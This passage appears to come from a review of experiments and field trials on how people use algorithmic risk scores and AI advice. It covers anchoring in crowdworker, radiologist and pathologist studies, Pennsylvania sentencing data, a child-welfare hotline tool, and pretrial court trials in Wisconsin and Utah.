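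| Task | Predict re-arrest in 25 cases with a score | Report 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays |
| Display | Probability only | Probability, plus a flag at 60% or above |
| Yes-no agreement when people saw the AI first | 65.4% | 91% |
| Yes-no agreement when people answered first | 65.4% | 89% |
| Whose probability estimates were closer to the AI's | Those who answered first | No clear difference |

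The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the order affected probability estimates in 2021 and yes-no answers in 2022. When the radiologists reported a finding as present, their probability estimates were about equally far from the AI's in both groups. The flag may explain why yes-no answers changed in 2022, because it gave the radiologists an answer to copy, which the crowdworkers didn't have.

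The second step also differed, because crowdworkers had to answer both questions again before they could go on, while radiologists could leave their diagnoses as they were. To change a diagnosis, radiologists had to reopen a judgment they had just finished on a task they do for a living. If people revise because they are asked again, one would expect few revisions from the radiologists.

The 2022 result is based on few people. One group had only eight radiologists, so one or two unusually stubborn ones could change the average. The researchers allowed for repeated answers by calculating their errors across participants, but they counted a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. The gap between 91% and 89% had a *p*-value of 0.04, which would not have met the 2021 standard.

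On the findings where experts most often agree, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. The effect was concentrated in less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%).

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have often used "anchoring" to mean that people moved their answers towards the AI's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight rose from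 0.41 to 0.48 when they had only ten seconds per image.

The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, but in 38 of 560 cases (7%) an expert moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the AI's estimate earlier would have made a difference. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. The AI and the experts were estimating the same true percentage, so an expert's second attempt would tend to be closer to the AI's figure than a poor first attempt, even if she never saw that figure. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

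In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) questions this use of the term. Advice from a fairly accurate AI, like a risk score, is informative, so following it need not be a bias.

Experiments that varied the order mostly agree with the radiology result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Some saw the AI's answer with the photographs, and others saw it only if their own first answer disagreed with it. People were less likely to follow advice that came after their first answer, but overall performance did not differ significantly.

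*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 240 trainee teachers. Half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading, and trainees who judged each classroom scenario before seeing the recommendation were less likely to be misled. According to the paper, this group also committed to an answer and reviewed it in a separate stage, so timing alone may not explain the result. The same caveat applies to the 2021 experiment, where combining these steps had the opposite effect on risk estimates.

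Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied whether 278 participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews before or after a set of actual reviews. Participants rated products after reading a description, and again after each of these two sources. The AI summary moved ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. The researchers call this anchoring, and their models account for repeated answers from each person. But a summary adds less once someone has read some of the reviews, so people may have had good reason to give it less weight when it came second.

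With a chatbot, the order can change the advice as well as the person's response to it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomized trial of AI help with medical diagnosis, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it gave a second opinion, but in only 3% when it answered first. The AI giving a second opinion had been given the clinician's diagnoses and may have repeated them. This could not happen in the 2021 experiment, because each offender's risk score was the same whatever the participant answered.

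## From crowdworkers' predictions to judges' decisions

Crowdworkers differ from judges in background, the effort they put into a case and the information they have. Fogliato and colleagues discuss all these differences, but their main objection to using crowdworkers as stand-ins is that judges make decisions as well as predictions.

### Time spent on each case

The survey software recorded how long each vignette was on screen before the participant answered both questions. The average was 15 seconds and the median 10. These figures include the revised answers of the score-after group, who had already read the vignette and took 9.4 seconds on average. Without that group's answers in the second part of the survey, the average was 17.5 seconds and the median 12.2. Many answers took less than five seconds, which suggests people often did not read the whole vignette.

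Total survey time, which earlier researchers had reported, was a poor guide to how long participants spent on each case. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 46.7 minutes between accepting the task and submitting it, while participants spent 28 minutes on the survey, including the instructions and questionnaires. Dividing these totals by 40 cases gives 70 and 42 seconds per case. The actual averages were about 17 seconds in the score-first group and 22 in the score-after group, counting both of that group's answers. The average person in the score-first group also spent 12% of her time on a single case, compared with 2.5% under an even split, probably because she took a break with the vignette open.

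Slower participants were only slightly more accurate. The correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.3, and it came mostly from people who rushed through the survey and did very badly. In the pilot, which had a flat fee and no attention checks, participants who saw the score with the vignette spent 9.7 seconds on a case, compared with 16.1 in the main study. The main study's bonus and attention checks may have made people more careful, or the checks may have removed careless participants.

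The anchoring result held without the fastest answers, but the strictest version of that test, with a ten-second cut-off, is less reassuring because it would have removed more than half of the revised answers. Revisions took 9.4 seconds on average, and a few long breaks pull that average above the median. People may also revise quickly without being careless, since they have just read the case.

### People and platforms

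The participants were 38.7 years old on average, and only 7% were 60 or over. About 80% had a college degree, compared with 32% of American adults over 25, and 62.5% were men. The shares of Black and white participants were close to the national shares. Judges are typically older, usually have legal training and read criminal records as part of their job. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the public or the judiciary, and suspect that Mechanical Turk workers are more open to new technology than most people.

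Participants also misjudged their own accuracy once feedback stopped. In the second part of the survey, they thought they had got 65.7% of cases right, but the true figure was 57.5%, and those who rated themselves highly did no better than the rest. While they were still getting feedback, the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy had been 0.49. The researchers suspect that judges overrate their predictions too, which could make them rely on a score less than the crowdworkers did.

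Results can also depend on where researchers recruit participants. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm that predicts better than they do. An earlier study had found that people are less reluctant if they can adjust the algorithm's predictions. Cheng and Chouldechova repeated that study on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and added versions in which participants could choose the training method or the input data.

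The full account of these experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), reports that the earlier finding was difficult to reproduce and held only in part. Choosing the training method reduced people's reluctance, but changing the inputs did not. A later replication with a different prediction task, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), again found that letting people adjust predictions helped. So the effect is probably real, but one crowdsourced sample cannot establish its size. The 2021 experiment used only Mechanical Turk, and its authors thought that another platform might change the results, especially those on time.

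### Information the vignettes leave out

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a risk tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is recorded facts such as age and criminal history. They write a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is useful information that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court.

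When participants in the 2021 study departed from the score, they had no information beyond the tool's to justify it. A judge who departs from the score may have heard something important that the tool lacks, or may have taken a dislike to the defendant. Vignette studies can show how people combine a score with facts the tool already has, but they provide little evidence of how well people judge when to overrule it.

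### Sentencing in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania data included judges' sentences, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare decisions to incarcerate with predictions of re-arrest. The state's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on the offense gravity score, which rates the most serious current charge, and the prior record score, which summarizes earlier convictions. Judges can depart from the recommended range but must explain why in writing.

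The researchers fitted the same model to three outcomes: whether the judge incarcerated the offender, whether the tool predicted re-arrest and whether a participant predicted re-arrest. For this comparison they set the tool's cut-off so that it predicted re-arrest as often as judges incarcerated people. The model was

log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × prior record score + *c* × offense gravity score

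Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change with each extra level. The coefficient of 0.49 for gravity gives *e*^0.49, or about 1.63, so the odds of incarceration are about 63% higher with each extra level of gravity.

| Outcome | Gravity coefficient | Change in odds per gravity level | Prior record coefficient | Change in odds per prior record level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
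| Judge incarcerates | 0.49 | +63% | 0.38 | +46% |
| Tool predicts re-arrest | 0.08 | +8% | 0.42 | +52% |
| Participant predicts re-arrest | 0.05 | +5% | 0.36 | +43% |

All three outcomes depend on the prior record to a similar degree, but gravity matters much more for incarceration. In the fitted models, an offender with a prior record score of 1 has a 22% chance of incarceration if the gravity score is 2 and a 76% chance if it is 7. The chance that a participant predicts re-arrest rises only from 56% to 62%.

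Drug cases are a concrete example:

| Drug offenders | Felony | Misdemeanor |
|---|---|---|
| Incarcerated | 68% | 21% |
| Re-arrested within three years | 47% | 45% |
| Participants predicted re-arrest | 66% | 59% |
| Tool predicted re-arrest | 43% | 52% |

Judges incarcerated people charged with felonies more than three times as often as people charged with lesser offenses, although police later re-arrested the two groups at nearly the same rate. Prison might have prevented some re-arrests among the felony group, but the researchers argue that this could not account for such a large gap.

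These figures don't show what the judges believed. A judge might have incarcerated felony offenders because she wrongly thought they were more likely to re-offend, in which case perceived risk would still explain her decisions. But the guidelines call for harsher punishment for more serious crimes regardless of risk, so the simpler explanation is that the judges followed the guidelines.

Even if judges revised their risk estimates as much as the participants did, the effect on sentences could be small. The score may also affect a case before sentencing. Pennsylvania's newly adopted tool helped determine when a court would order a pre-sentence report, which gives the judge more information about the offender. In New Jersey, officials also used a risk tool to choose between a summons and an arrest warrant. An experiment in which participants make one prediction per case leaves out these steps.

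### Lay people making the decision

Experimenters can at least ask lay people to make decisions as well as predictions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) studied the predictions and decisions of 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers in cases about pretrial release and government home-improvement loans. The paper appeared in the same journal issue as the study by Fogliato and colleagues.

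Green and Chen divided a decision into two stages. A person estimates the risk, then weighs it against other considerations, such as the harm of detaining someone before trial. Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score improves the first stage and doesn't change the second. Testing whether the second stage changes requires comparing people who perceive the same risk. Suppose that, among defendants they judge to have a 50% risk, people without a score detain 30% and people with one detain 40%. Since both groups perceive the same risk, the score must have changed how much weight people gave it.

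Workers' predictions became more accurate when they saw the score, but the way they turned predictions into decisions also changed. In the pretrial cases, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid. The pretrial effect is small, and the workers' answers did not send anyone to jail. Still, it is evidence that a score can affect decisions in ways that a change in predictions does not capture.

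Green and Chen also describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The experiment recorded only decisions, so it could not distinguish a change in how risky the judges thought a defendant was from a change in how much weight they gave that risk.

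### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Fogliato and Chouldechova had already studied professionals using a risk tool at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 referrals to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from January 2015 to December 2017. Workers there decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

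After the tool was introduced, the county still investigated about 45% of referrals, but it chose different cases. Among referrals that met the criterion for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers investigated only 66% of the cases that showed a flag on the screen, so they did not simply obey the tool.

A software fault provided an unplanned test by wrongly setting some inputs to zero, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. When this made a flag wrong, workers investigated 57% of cases. The 66% figure includes these wrong flags, so the rate for correct ones must have been higher. Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others.

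A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the model's intended output, which may itself be inaccurate for the child. But the outcomes after investigation support the workers. Of the investigations in that 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case in more than half of those where the score was too low and in 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. The workers had also learnt the job before the tool arrived. The 2021 participants had neither advantage, so their failure to improve on the tool is not evidence that professionals can't catch its errors. But the hotline study compares periods before and after the tool was introduced, without random assignment, so it can't show which part of the arrangement made the difference.

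### Two court trials

The best evidence on judges comes from randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use shortly after an arrest. It uses age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommended decision, which judges see along with the scores.

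Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported early results from Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the arrest or about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

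The analysis covered 1,891 first hearings. The judge released people on a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no money, in 705 of 943 cases (74.8%) without the scores and 705 of 948 (74.4%) with them. There were hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but little sign that they affected racial differences.

Individual decisions can change even when the total does not. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the scores and 75.5% with them, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0).

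The researchers then tested whether the decisions had become more accurate. They counted it as an error to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or to release someone who then got into trouble. Nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random assignment still allows the two groups' error rates to be compared. The number of people wrongly given cash bail equals the number who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, minus the number who received one and did stay out of trouble. The number who would have stayed out of trouble should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The researchers found no change in the error rate.

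The tool's recommendations alone did worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The tool recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% of cases without the scores. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, the tool was nearly nine points more accurate than the participants. The judge's extra information may explain some of this reversal, but the outcome used to count errors also matters. Only about 6% of defendants were re-arrested for a violent crime, so a rule that imposes cash bail more often will usually make more errors on that outcome. The result therefore reflects the local formula's strictness as much as the tool's ability to rank people.

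In Utah the tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four counties with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges made the initial decision from an online file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police statement of a paragraph or two and any criminal history they chose to look up. Random assignment determined whether they also saw the tool's output.

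Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the scores and 46.1% with them. When the tool recommended release, judges demanded cash 80% of the time if they could not see the recommendation and 72% if they could. Their agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%. The decisions changed, but these figures don't show whether they improved, because it is unknown what would have happened if the judges had decided differently.

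### How far the field and lay results agree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude, from a review that was not exhaustive, that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. The two trials and the 2021 experiment fit this description. Yes-no agreement with the tool rose by 3.7 points in the 2021 experiment, 5.6 in Wisconsin and about 6 in Utah. Accuracy barely changed in the 2021 experiment or in Wisconsin.

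The similar numbers may be partly a coincidence. Judges saw an explicit recommendation and decided whether to impose cash bail, while participants saw only a probability and predicted re-arrest. Both trials also randomized cases or defendants instead of judges, so a judge could have applied what she learnt from the scores to cases where she did not see them, which would make the measured effect too small.

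An experiment on individual crowdworkers cannot detect some of the effects risk tools have in courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after courts adopted a risk tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. The first cause, a difference between courts, could widen the gap statewide even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The 2021 data show no racial difference in the scores' influence, but that does not rule out this effect.

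Experiments with lay people are cheaper and faster than field trials, and they give the experimenter more control. The 531 participants in 2021 earned about $2,600 in total, while the Wisconsin trial assigned cases for 30 months and planned a two-year follow-up. An experimenter can change only one feature of the display, and can show people deliberately wrong scores, which would be unethical at a child-abuse hotline. Green and Chen add that field data arrive only after a tool has affected many people, so a cheap test beforehand could catch some problems. They also point to research in which judges showed many of the same biases as lay people.

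Fogliato and colleagues wrote that they would not be surprised if judges' risk predictions showed largely the same patterns as their participants'. That is plausible for the broad finding that people move part of the way towards a score, but less certain for the effect of timing, because the radiologists in the 2022 study agreed with the AI more when they saw its output first. Neither court trial varied when judges saw the score. Utah's judges already enter their decisions online, so a future trial there could ask some of them to record a provisional decision before the score appears.
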